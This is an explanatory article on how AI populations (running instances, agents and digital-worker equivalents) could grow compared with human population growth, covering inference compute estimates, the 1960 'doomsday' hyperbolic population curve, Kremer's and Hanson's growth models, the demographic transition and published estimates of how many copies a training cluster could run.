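# How fast AI populations and their operating speeds could grow, compared with human population growth

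## What is counted, and how growth is measured

An AI population is the number of copies of an AI system running at the same moment. A company that has trained a capable model can run many copies of it on the chips it owns or rents. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, the growth of AI populations matters economically because labour limits how fast an economy can grow, and companies have been doubling their stocks of AI chips in about a year, while nobody can double the human workforce that quickly. The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, by a little over 2% a year. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

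Any comparison of AI and human population growth depends heavily on the unit counted. A census counts people, who have one body each and work at broadly similar speeds. Software has no equivalent unit, and reasonable ways of converting one company's chips into a number of workers give results that differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Models and instances

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train the most capable models on tens of thousands of chips, while a few dozen are enough to run one. After training, a developer can load the weights onto as many sets of chips as it can get. Each running session is an instance, or copy, with its own input, output, and record of what it has read and written so far. Inference is the running of trained models, and inference compute is the computation this uses.

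Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store the intermediate results in a cache. During decoding, they produce the output one token at a time, and for each token they must read the weights and the session's cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to the chips. Reading the weights is slow, but one read can serve many sessions, so operators group sessions into batches.

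Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how the number of users affects speed on one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. If each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds. These can overlap, so the total time is whichever is longer. The two times are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, extra users raise the rack's total output. Above it, total output stays flat and each extra user slows the others. At 870 users, each would get about 770 tokens per second, and with twice as many users, each would get half that. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the threshold drops to 130 users.

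These are idealised figures. After allowing for a common speed-up technique and fitting the model to measured runs, Epoch AI put the rack's output for the shorter requests at about 400,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 11,000 instances at 35 tokens per second each, which Epoch AI took as the slowest speed users would accept. The number of instances a rack can run therefore depends on how slowly each one may run.

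### Agents

An agent is an instance that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, opens a file, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The record of these steps grows as the agent works, so an agent usually takes up more memory than a short chat.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), published in June by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, directly measures how many agents each chip can serve. The test replays real coding-agent sessions and finds the largest number of agents a system can serve at once without missing its speed targets. According to NVIDIA, whose chips led the first results, the requests average about 27,000 tokens and the simulated tool calls have a median delay of one second. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a target of 30 tokens per second, NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips served 57.5 agents each, and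 its older H200 chips served 1.4 each.

A 72-chip GB300 rack would thus hold about 4,100 agents, compared with the 11,000 short chats calculated for the somewhat weaker GB200 rack. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but longer sessions would reduce the number a rack can hold.

### The first identity: how many can run

The number of instances follows from three quantities:

AI population = inference compute available × utilisation ÷ compute needed per instance

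Compute here means arithmetic operations per second, usually floating-point operations (FLOP). Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP for each weight the model activates, so running an instance takes roughly two FLOP times the number of active weights times its speed in tokens per second.

Epoch AI estimated, for example, that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s in the second half of 2025, and that 44% of it, or about 480,000 H100s, went to inference. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 35 tokens per second, an instance would need 3.5 to 21 trillion FLOP per second, so the fleet could run about 5 to 33 million instances.

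That is an estimate of capacity, the number of instances the hardware could run regardless of demand. Epoch AI also used usage data to estimate how many instances are actually running. It took about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, assumed 4,000 tokens for each, and added a quarter more for software that calls the model directly. This gave 20 trillion tokens a day, or 6 to 7 million instances at an average moment, which is near the bottom of the capacity range.

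Utilisation covers two separate losses. First, chips fall short of their rated speed even when fully loaded. In Epoch AI's fit to measured runs, they reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Second, demand varies through the day, so some capacity goes unused when demand is low. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged use at quieter times. An estimate of capacity should include only the first loss, while a count of running instances has to include both. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is about how many agents the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run, which is a question of capacity.

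### The second identity: how much work they do

Counting instances says little about output until speed, hours and quality come in:

Work done per year = instances × operating speed × hours run × quality relative to a human

Operating speed is how fast one instance works, measured in tokens per second or as a multiple of a human rate, which must be specified because there are several. According to Epoch AI, a model was considered fast enough a few years ago if it kept up with a human reader, but agents have made that standard obsolete. A digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches one full-time human on tasks the AI can already do.

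For the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI put human thinking at 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or a little over 8 per second. An instance producing 35 tokens per second is about 4.2 times as fast as a person, and it can run for 24 hours instead of 8. If each of its tokens were worth as much as a human one, it would do the work of about 12.6 people. Epoch AI's central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day corresponds to 6.3 million instances running around the clock. Multiplying by 12.6 gives about 80 million digital workers.

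The weakest assumption is that an AI token does as much work as a human one. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has tested models on software tasks that take humans a known amount of time. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so matching a person's eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million. At that rate, each AI token does between 3% and 30% of the work of a human one, and the estimate of 80 million falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. An AI token can also do more work than a human one, as in translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

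An older method divides the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute, often 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For the same fleet, this gives about 100,000 workers.

| Counted on OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 (GPT-5) |
| Instances at 35 tokens per second | about 6 million |
| Agents at the same speed, with long inputs | about 2 million |
| Digital workers, by brain compute | about 100,000 |
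| Digital workers, by METR's software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Digital workers, by human thinking speed | about 80 million |

The figure for agents is the roughest because it scales down the number of instances by a ratio that Epoch AI found on newer chips with a different model. In that setup, total output with inputs of 25,000 tokens was less than a third of its level with inputs of 8,000. The rows for digital workers do not count jobs. If a system cannot do a task however many tokens it uses, its quality on that task is zero, and more instances do not help.

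### Where growth comes from

An AI population can grow through more chips, better chips, a larger share of chips used for inference, or models that need less computation. OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough split between the first two. Its data centres' power draw rose 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold. More hardware, measured by power, accounts for a factor of 9.5, and better hardware for the remaining factor of 1.8.

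Measuring only raw computing capacity can understate how much better chips help agents, because memory and the links between chips matter too. Capacity for agents' work grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The share of chips used for inference cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI used more of its compute for research and training than for inference in 2024, and split it about evenly in 2025. Using all of it for inference would double the number of instances once, but the company would have to stop developing new models.

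More efficient models can increase either the number of instances or the work each one does. If a developer gets the same performance from a smaller model, each instance needs less compute, so more instances fit on the same chips. If a model solves a problem in fewer tokens, the number of instances stays the same but each does more work. Developers can gain some of this efficiency through extra training, for instance by training a small model for longer than usual or on the outputs of a larger one.

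Epoch AI models the trade-off between training and inference compute by treating output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c measures how much inference a given increase in training saves. Its earlier work suggested that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling inference compute doubles the number of copies and doubling training compute doubles the output per unit of inference compute, so doubling both quadruples output. In practice, the trade-off works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

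### Growth factors and doubling times

Demographers usually give growth in per cent a year, and writers on AI tend to give a growth factor g, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Doubling times put the two on one scale. After t years of steady growth a quantity has multiplied by gᵗ, so it has doubled when gᵗ = 2, which gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Growth of 2% a year means g = 1.02, for which the formula gives a doubling time of 420 months, or 35 years. Growth by a factor of 4 a year gives 6 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists its trends in both forms, which can be used to check the formula. Training compute for leading language models grows 5 times a year and doubles every 5.2 months, while chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and doubles every 1.7 years. The formula assumes steady growth, which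 cannot last long at high growth factors. In the 35 years that a population growing at 2% a year takes to double, a quantity that quadruples every year would double 70 times, reaching about 10²¹ times its starting size.

Growth factors from separate causes multiply. OpenAI's power capacity grew about 3.1-fold a year and its computing power per watt about 1.3-fold, so its total computing power grew about 4-fold a year.

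A growth factor may also describe either a total, such as a population, or the additions to it, such as births. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The first figure includes a surge in sales in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards that rate.

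### Lifespans and individuals

Human populations change through births and deaths, which both depend on age, but an AI instance does not age. It starts when someone sends a request and stops when the task ends, when its record reaches the maximum length the model can handle, or when an operator shuts it down. At 35 tokens per second, a 1,000-token reply takes about half a minute. The METR tasks that take a person an hour would take GPT-5 between 48 minutes and 8 hours. An operator can also save a session's record and resume from the same point a month later.

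The number of sessions running at once is the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last. Four billion ChatGPT replies a day, at just under two minutes each, come to about 5 million in progress at any moment. Counting each of the day's replies as a new member of the population would give a figure hundreds of times larger.

A count of instances does not establish how many individuals there are, if any. All 6 million instances in the OpenAI example share one set of weights and differ only in what they have read and written. An operator can copy a session halfway through, which leaves two instances with the same past, and an agent can start further instances for parts of its task and merge their results. Someone who identifies the individual with the weights would count one, and someone who identifies it with the session would count millions, though the amount of work done is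 the same.

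## How the human population grew

The obvious unit for a human population is the person, but for most of history nobody counted everyone. The United Nations' detailed world population series begins in 1950. Earlier figures are reconstructions from tax rolls, army lists, the remains of settlements, and guesses about how many people a given kind of farming could feed.

The table below takes its figures up to 1800 from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, as do many long-run studies. The ranges come from the US Census Bureau's list of published estimates. Today's figure, 8.3 billion, is the UN estimate cited in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

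| Year | Population | Range of estimates | Average growth since the previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC, around the start of farming | 4 million | 1 to 10 million | | |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 170 to 400 million | 0.04% a year | 1,850 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 810 million to 1.1 billion | 0.09% a year | 750 years |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 2.4 to 2.6 billion | 0.7% a year | 100 years |
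| 2026 | 8.3 billion | | 1.6% a year | 44 years |

The last row averages a growth rate that rose and then fell. The rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, which would double the population in about 33 years. It is now about 0.85% a year, at which doubling would take about 80 years.

### Hyperbolic growth

Up to the 1960s, on these figures, each doubling took less time than the one before. Exponential growth cannot produce that pattern. If a population N grows at a constant rate r, then dN/dt = rN, and every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that the growth rate is itself proportional to the population, so that it equals kN for some constant k. Then:

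dN/dt = kN²

Dividing by N² and integrating gives 1/N = k(T − t), where the starting population fixes the date T. Turning this over gives:

N = 1 ÷ (k(T − t))

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N rises without limit, which is called hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), and the population doubles each time the remaining interval halves. With 64 years left, the next three doublings take 32, 16 and 8 years, and the pattern continues so that infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

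Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They contrasted people with other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise and eventually stops. People can communicate and form coalitions, and *Doomsday* treats a sufficiently connected population as a single player in a game against nature. Adding people might make that coalition more effective, so growth would speed up as the population rose.

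To test the idea, they let the growth rate vary with a power of the population and estimated that power from the data. This gives N = K ÷ (T − t)ᵐ, which is the simple hyperbola when m is 1. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve by least squares, which gave m = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. That value of T corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

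Putting dates into the formula shows where it worked.

| Year | Population from the 1960 formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 to 400 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | about 900 million |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

For more than thirty years after the paper came out, the formula's estimates were too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his own 1987 follow-up paper, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* also puts the population ahead of the formula in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population started to lag in about 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*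 (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) places the visible divergence much earlier, in the late 1970s.

The dates differ partly because the population's growth rate fell below the formula's before its total did. The formula implies growth of about 1.6% a year in 1965, when the real rate was above 2%. By the mid-1970s the formula's rate had risen to 1.9% and the real rate had fallen to about the same level. The population then grew more slowly than the formula implies, but its earlier, faster growth kept the total above the formula's for nearly two decades.

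After that the gap widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), demographers objected early on that no human population can double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula doesn't include ages, pregnancies or deaths, which could have set such a limit.

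Readers disagree about how seriously the date in the 1960 paper was meant. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek, but with a serious point about how a society can regulate itself. The paper's ending partly supports this reading. It proposes a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population at a chosen level by roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, without a worldwide control mechanism and mostly through families' own choices.

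### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper offered coalitions as a loose explanation for why population growth should speed up as the population gets larger. Kremer gave a more exact explanation by combining an old theory of population with a newer theory of invention.

The old theory comes from Thomas Malthus, an English economist who wrote around 1800. Land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less food than the last. When technology improves, people eat better, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population but no lasting rise in income per person.

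In symbols, let output be Y = A × Nᵅ, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is then A × Nᵅ⁻¹. If population always adjusts to hold this at a subsistence level y, it follows that:

N = (A ÷ y)^(1/(1 − α))

The population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. When α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

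Kremer's second ingredient is that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many improvements, and everyone can use them. Technology then grows at a rate gN, where g measures inventiveness per head. Combining the two ingredients gives a population growth rate of gN/(1 − α), which is proportional to N, as in the equation for hyperbolic growth.

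Every doubling should therefore take about the same number of years of human life, which is about 120 billion person-years on the 1960 curve. A population of 100 million takes about nine centuries to accumulate that many as it doubles, and a population of three billion takes about three decades. Carter (2022) similarly observes in *Doomsday Revisited* that each doubling of humanity has involved a roughly constant number of people, on the order of ten billion. If inventiveness per person is constant, people also produce about the same number of ideas during each doubling.

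Kremer checked his theory against population estimates going back to one million BC and found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population until well into the twentieth century. That test relies on the same uncertain figures as the 1960 fit. His other test, which relies on them less, compares several regions that were separated around 10,000 BC, when the last ice age ended and rising seas cut the land bridges between them. Their inhabitants then had little or no contact until Europeans began crossing the oceans around 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which could hold more people from the start, should have advanced further and become more densely settled.

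The regions ranked broadly as the theory predicts. By Kremer's figures, the connected land mass of Europe, Asia and Africa had about 4.9 people per square kilometre in about 1500, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia fewer than 0.03. Much of the Americas had farming and some areas had large cities, while Australians lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Tasmania, with a few thousand people, had a simpler set of tools than the Australian mainland. The population of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, died out thousands of years after the separation.

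Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways besides size. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) attributes much of Eurasia's lead to its stock of plants and animals suitable for farming, and to its long east-west axis, along which crops could spread without a change of climate. Kremer's figure for the Americas, 14 million people, is also low compared with many others. In 1992 the geographer William Denevan estimated about 54 million, which would raise the density to about 1.4 people per square kilometre. With his estimate, the regions stay in the same order, but the gap shrinks from more than tenfold to between three- and fourfold. The comparison is fair evidence that larger populations helped technology advance, but it doesn't establish the exact relation, because a growth rate that rose with the square root of population would produce much the same ranking.

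### A smooth curve or a series of eras

Acceleration over thousands of years could also come from a series of steady exponential eras, each faster than the last, rather than from a single law. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that a combination of such eras was a good fit for estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 6 years under industry. For most of history these estimates track population closely, because they are based on the assumption that people lived near subsistence.

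The two readings differ over what happened between the transitions. If growth was hyperbolic, it should have sped up throughout the farming era, as each century's larger population produced more ideas. Hanson argues instead that the growth rate stays roughly constant within an era, and that nearly all the acceleration comes when a new way of producing things takes over. He noted that each era grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and made what he described as a weak suggestion that another era might follow, with a doubling time measured in days. There have been only two transitions since hunting began, which is very little evidence for predicting a third.

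A deterministic hyperbola rises smoothly, so it also can't account for periods when the human population stopped growing or fell. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that a population of roughly 200 million barely changed for more than 500 years in antiquity, and that growth was interrupted again around the Black Death.

David Roodman added chance to the equation in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks raise or lower it, with lasting effects. A plague or the fall of an empire counts as a series of negative shocks, and the model can be used to calculate the probability of any observed stretch of history. Roodman fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In its projections, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

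He took this as a sign that the process behind the historical data is unstable and must eventually change course, not as a literal forecast, since nothing physical can become infinite. Growth was also faster during industrialization than the model predicted from earlier history, and slower in recent decades. These errors are what one would expect under Hanson's reading, in which a sharp break in the eighteenth or nineteenth century was followed by steadier growth. A defender of the hyperbola can answer that the recent slowdown has a known cause, which is that population stopped responding to output.

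The early population data are too weak to settle the argument. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that many of the standard figures are based on little evidence, and that later datasets repeat them until they seem independently confirmed. Some figures are based on assumptions about how fast populations grew, so they can't be used to test a theory of growth.

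Whether population growth accelerated after AD 1 depends on which estimate is used for that date. If the population was 170 million, the average growth rate more than doubled between the first ten thousand years of the record and the next eighteen hundred. If it was 400 million, growth averaged about 0.046% a year before AD 1 and about 0.045% from then until 1800, so it did not accelerate. The higher estimate would fit Hanson's account of steady growth in the farming era, and the lower one would fit Kremer's model.

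Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular curve by calculating the growth rate between neighbouring dates, using 206 data points since 12,000 BC. They found near-exponential growth over much of the first nine thousand years, with a jump to a rate about 4.5 times higher after roughly 5500 BC, and hyperbolic growth for about 290 years of the industrial period. However, they produced their series by numerically filtering scattered estimates, which can create smooth stretches that are not in the underlying evidence. The evidence for the acceleration between about 1700 and the 1960s is much stronger than the evidence for any earlier pattern.

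### Why the acceleration ended

Human population growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall from high to low levels and birth rates later do the same. Leaving migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate, so the timing of the two declines determines how much the population grows.

Before the transition, women have many children, but many of those children die young, so the population grows slowly or not at all. Then the death rate falls as food supplies become more reliable, cities get clean water and sewers, and vaccines and antibiotics arrive. The birth rate stays high for a generation or more, so the population grows quickly. In the 1960s, when much of Asia, Africa and Latin America was at this stage, the world had about 35 births and 15 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, which gives growth of about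 2% a year.

Births fall next, because parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to reach the family size they want, and contraception makes it easier to stop having children. The world now has about 16 births and 8 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, cited in Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman.

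A population keeps growing for decades after families get smaller. Swiaczny explains that the large generations born earlier are now reaching the age at which women have children, so total births stay high even though each woman has fewer. Longer lives also add to the total. Once the smaller generations reach that age, births fall further.

This delay makes population fairly predictable over a few decades but much less so over a century. The United Nations (2024) projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN put the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. Getting from 8.3 billion to that peak would take average growth of less than 0.4% a year.

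Recent birth figures suggest that the peak could come sooner. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) says China's population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. It also cites the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, in which the world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie considers that scenario too extreme to become the UN's main forecast, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect something close to it. According to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, they calculate that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026 and that, on present trends, the population will peak at about 9 billion by 2056.

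Falling child mortality explains why parents could have fewer births, but not why they came to want fewer surviving children as they grew richer. In Malthus's account, more income led to more children. Oded Galor and David Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), proposed a mechanism that reverses this link. Parents in their model care about both how many children they have and how much those children will be able to earn. Raising a child takes a basic amount of the parent's time, τ, and educating the child takes a further amount, e.

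Very poor parents must first earn enough to survive, and only the time left over can go to children. A rise in wages frees some of that time, so they have more. Above a certain income, parents devote a fixed share of their time, γ, to children, and the number they have is:

n = γ ÷ (τ + e)

Wages do not appear in this formula because their two effects cancel in the model. A richer parent can afford more children, but each hour spent on them also costs more in lost earnings. Education does change family size. Galor and Weil assume that faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, because educated people adapt better to new methods. Parents respond by raising e, and n falls. If a parent gives 30% of her time to children and a child without schooling takes 10%, she has three children. If schooling doubles the time each child takes, she has one and a half.

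The model also explains the order of events. Slow technological progress first lets the population grow, and a larger population speeds up progress, as in Kremer's model. Early industrial growth raises both incomes and family size. Once progress is fast enough to make education worthwhile, parents switch from having more children to investing more in each, and income per person starts to grow quickly.

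European history only partly fits this explanation. Births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before the country had industrialised or sent most of its children to school. In the 1970s and 1980s, a large Princeton study of Europe's provinces found that fertility began to decline at very different levels of income and education, and often at about the same time in places that shared a language or culture. Returns to schooling are probably one cause among several, along with child survival, contraception, women's wages and the example of neighbours. These causes mostly lower fertility, and no country has yet returned to the large families of its past after growing rich.

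The demographic transition broke the feedback loop in Kremer's theory because extra output no longer produces extra people. More researchers still produce more ideas, and ideas still raise output. World output has grown more than tenfold since 1950, while the population has slightly more than tripled, and most of the gain has gone into higher incomes. Kremer had allowed for this by letting population growth fall at high incomes, so his model does not predict an infinite population at a finite date. In some recent growth models, growth could accelerate again, but this depends on AI serving as a form of labour that can be produced with output.

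## How many copies a training cluster could run

Once a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it. The oldest way to estimate an AI population is to divide the training cluster's computing power by the computing power one copy needs. Forecasters relied on this method between 2022 and 2024, when they knew little about how many chips each developer had. Their best-known estimates ranged from a few hundred thousand copies to several hundred million.

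### From training compute to copies

Let N be the number of weights in a model and D the number of tokens in its training data. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training also requires calculating how to adjust each weight, which takes about another 4N operations per token. Training compute C is therefore about 6ND operations.

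Developers can spend a given C on a larger model or on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the best results came from about 20 tokens of data per weight. Setting D = 20N gives:

C = 6N × 20N = 120N²

At 2N operations per token, that is enough compute to generate 60N tokens. If training lasted T seconds, the same chips can generate 60N ÷ T tokens per second. With each copy running at s tokens per second:

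copies = 60N ÷ (s × T)

For example, training a model with a trillion weights (N = 10¹²) uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the training run lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, the cluster performs 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. One copy running at 10 tokens per second needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the cluster can run 600,000 copies at once.

Since N is the square root of C ÷ 120, the formula can also be written in terms of training compute:

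copies = √(30C) ÷ (s × T)

With a hundred times the training compute, a developer would train a model ten times as large, and each copy would take ten times as much compute to run. The cluster would be a hundred times as powerful, so it could run ten times as many copies. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. If training runs stay the same length, the number of copies of the newest model would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year and double roughly every ten months.

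The number of copies also depends on the ratio of training data to weights. Developers often train a smaller model on much more data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With 200 tokens per weight and the same 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would have about 320 billion weights and the cluster could run 1.9 million copies.

### The main estimates

One of the largest estimates comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which Holden Karnofsky published on Cold Takes while he helped run Open Philanthropy. He imagined an AI system, arriving around 2036, that could do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumed it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The amount of compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer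 could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compared with 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

That total is in copy-years, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. A cluster that did the training in 10⁷ seconds (about four months) could run a billion copies at once, and over the same period they would use as much compute as the training did.

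Karnofsky based his figures on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI partly from estimates of how much computation the brain does. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy was about a tenth of the report's central figure. The 20-to-1 rule gives a much higher figure. A model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would have about 90 trillion weights and need 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce 10 tokens per second, so the same cluster would run 55 million copies.

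Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, based his estimate on an existing model, GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), he estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing 10 words per second. He had estimated that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies a cluster performing 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred about 500 billion weights from the 20-to-1 rule. Each token would then take 10¹² FLOP, and the cluster could produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson treated 10 words as 10 tokens, but 10 words are about 13 tokens, which would lower the number of copies to 225,000.

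He expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. The number grows tenfold with each generation because he assumed each would have ten times the weights and ten times the data, and so a hundred times the training compute. The same method can give far larger numbers if the assumed training run is larger. In a 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance, Davidson considered a system that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. If developers used as much compute to run copies for a year as they had used for training, they could run about 3 trillion copies.

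Cotra and Piper claimed in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. A laboratory of 1,000 people would then have 100 million workers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also arrived at about 100 million human equivalents in *Situational Awareness* (2024), but he disagreed with Davidson about costs. Davidson expected each new model to cost more to run because it would be larger. Aschenbrenner noted that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, and assumed that better algorithms would keep offsetting the growth in size. If the cost per token stays flat, the number of copies rises in proportion to training compute instead of its square root. A ten-thousandfold increase in training compute then gives 10,000 times as many copies, compared with 100 times as many under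 Davidson's assumption.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known estimate, which describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said the number of instances matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. As evidence for the speed, he noted that models at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Larger models tended to be slower and newer chips faster, but he judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

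Amodei gave no calculation for the number of instances, but the formula gives a similar number. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2027 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster that could finish that run in 10⁷ seconds could run about 3.5 million copies at 10 tokens per second. At about 33 tokens per second, enough to write a 500-word page in 20 seconds, it could run about a million.

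In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated his definition and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as a human. He chose the figure of 50 million for a thought experiment about national security and did not calculate it from a cluster's capacity. In August 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, said he thought powerful AI was on track to be buildable at the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027.

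### Why the answers differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the size of the training run, which differs by a factor of more than 30,000 between Davidson's GPT-4 estimate and Karnofsky's. Most of the rest comes from the computing power assumed for each copy. The table below varies only that assumption, for a cluster that could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds. In 2024, Epoch AI thought a run of about that size was the largest feasible by 2030. Where the computing power needed depends on speed, each copy produces 10 tokens per second.

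| Assumption about the cost of a copy | FLOP per second per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| As much training data as GPT-3, with all extra compute going into a larger model | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 9,000 |
| High brain-based figure | 10¹⁶ | 2 million |
| Middle brain-based figure | 10¹⁵ | 20 million |
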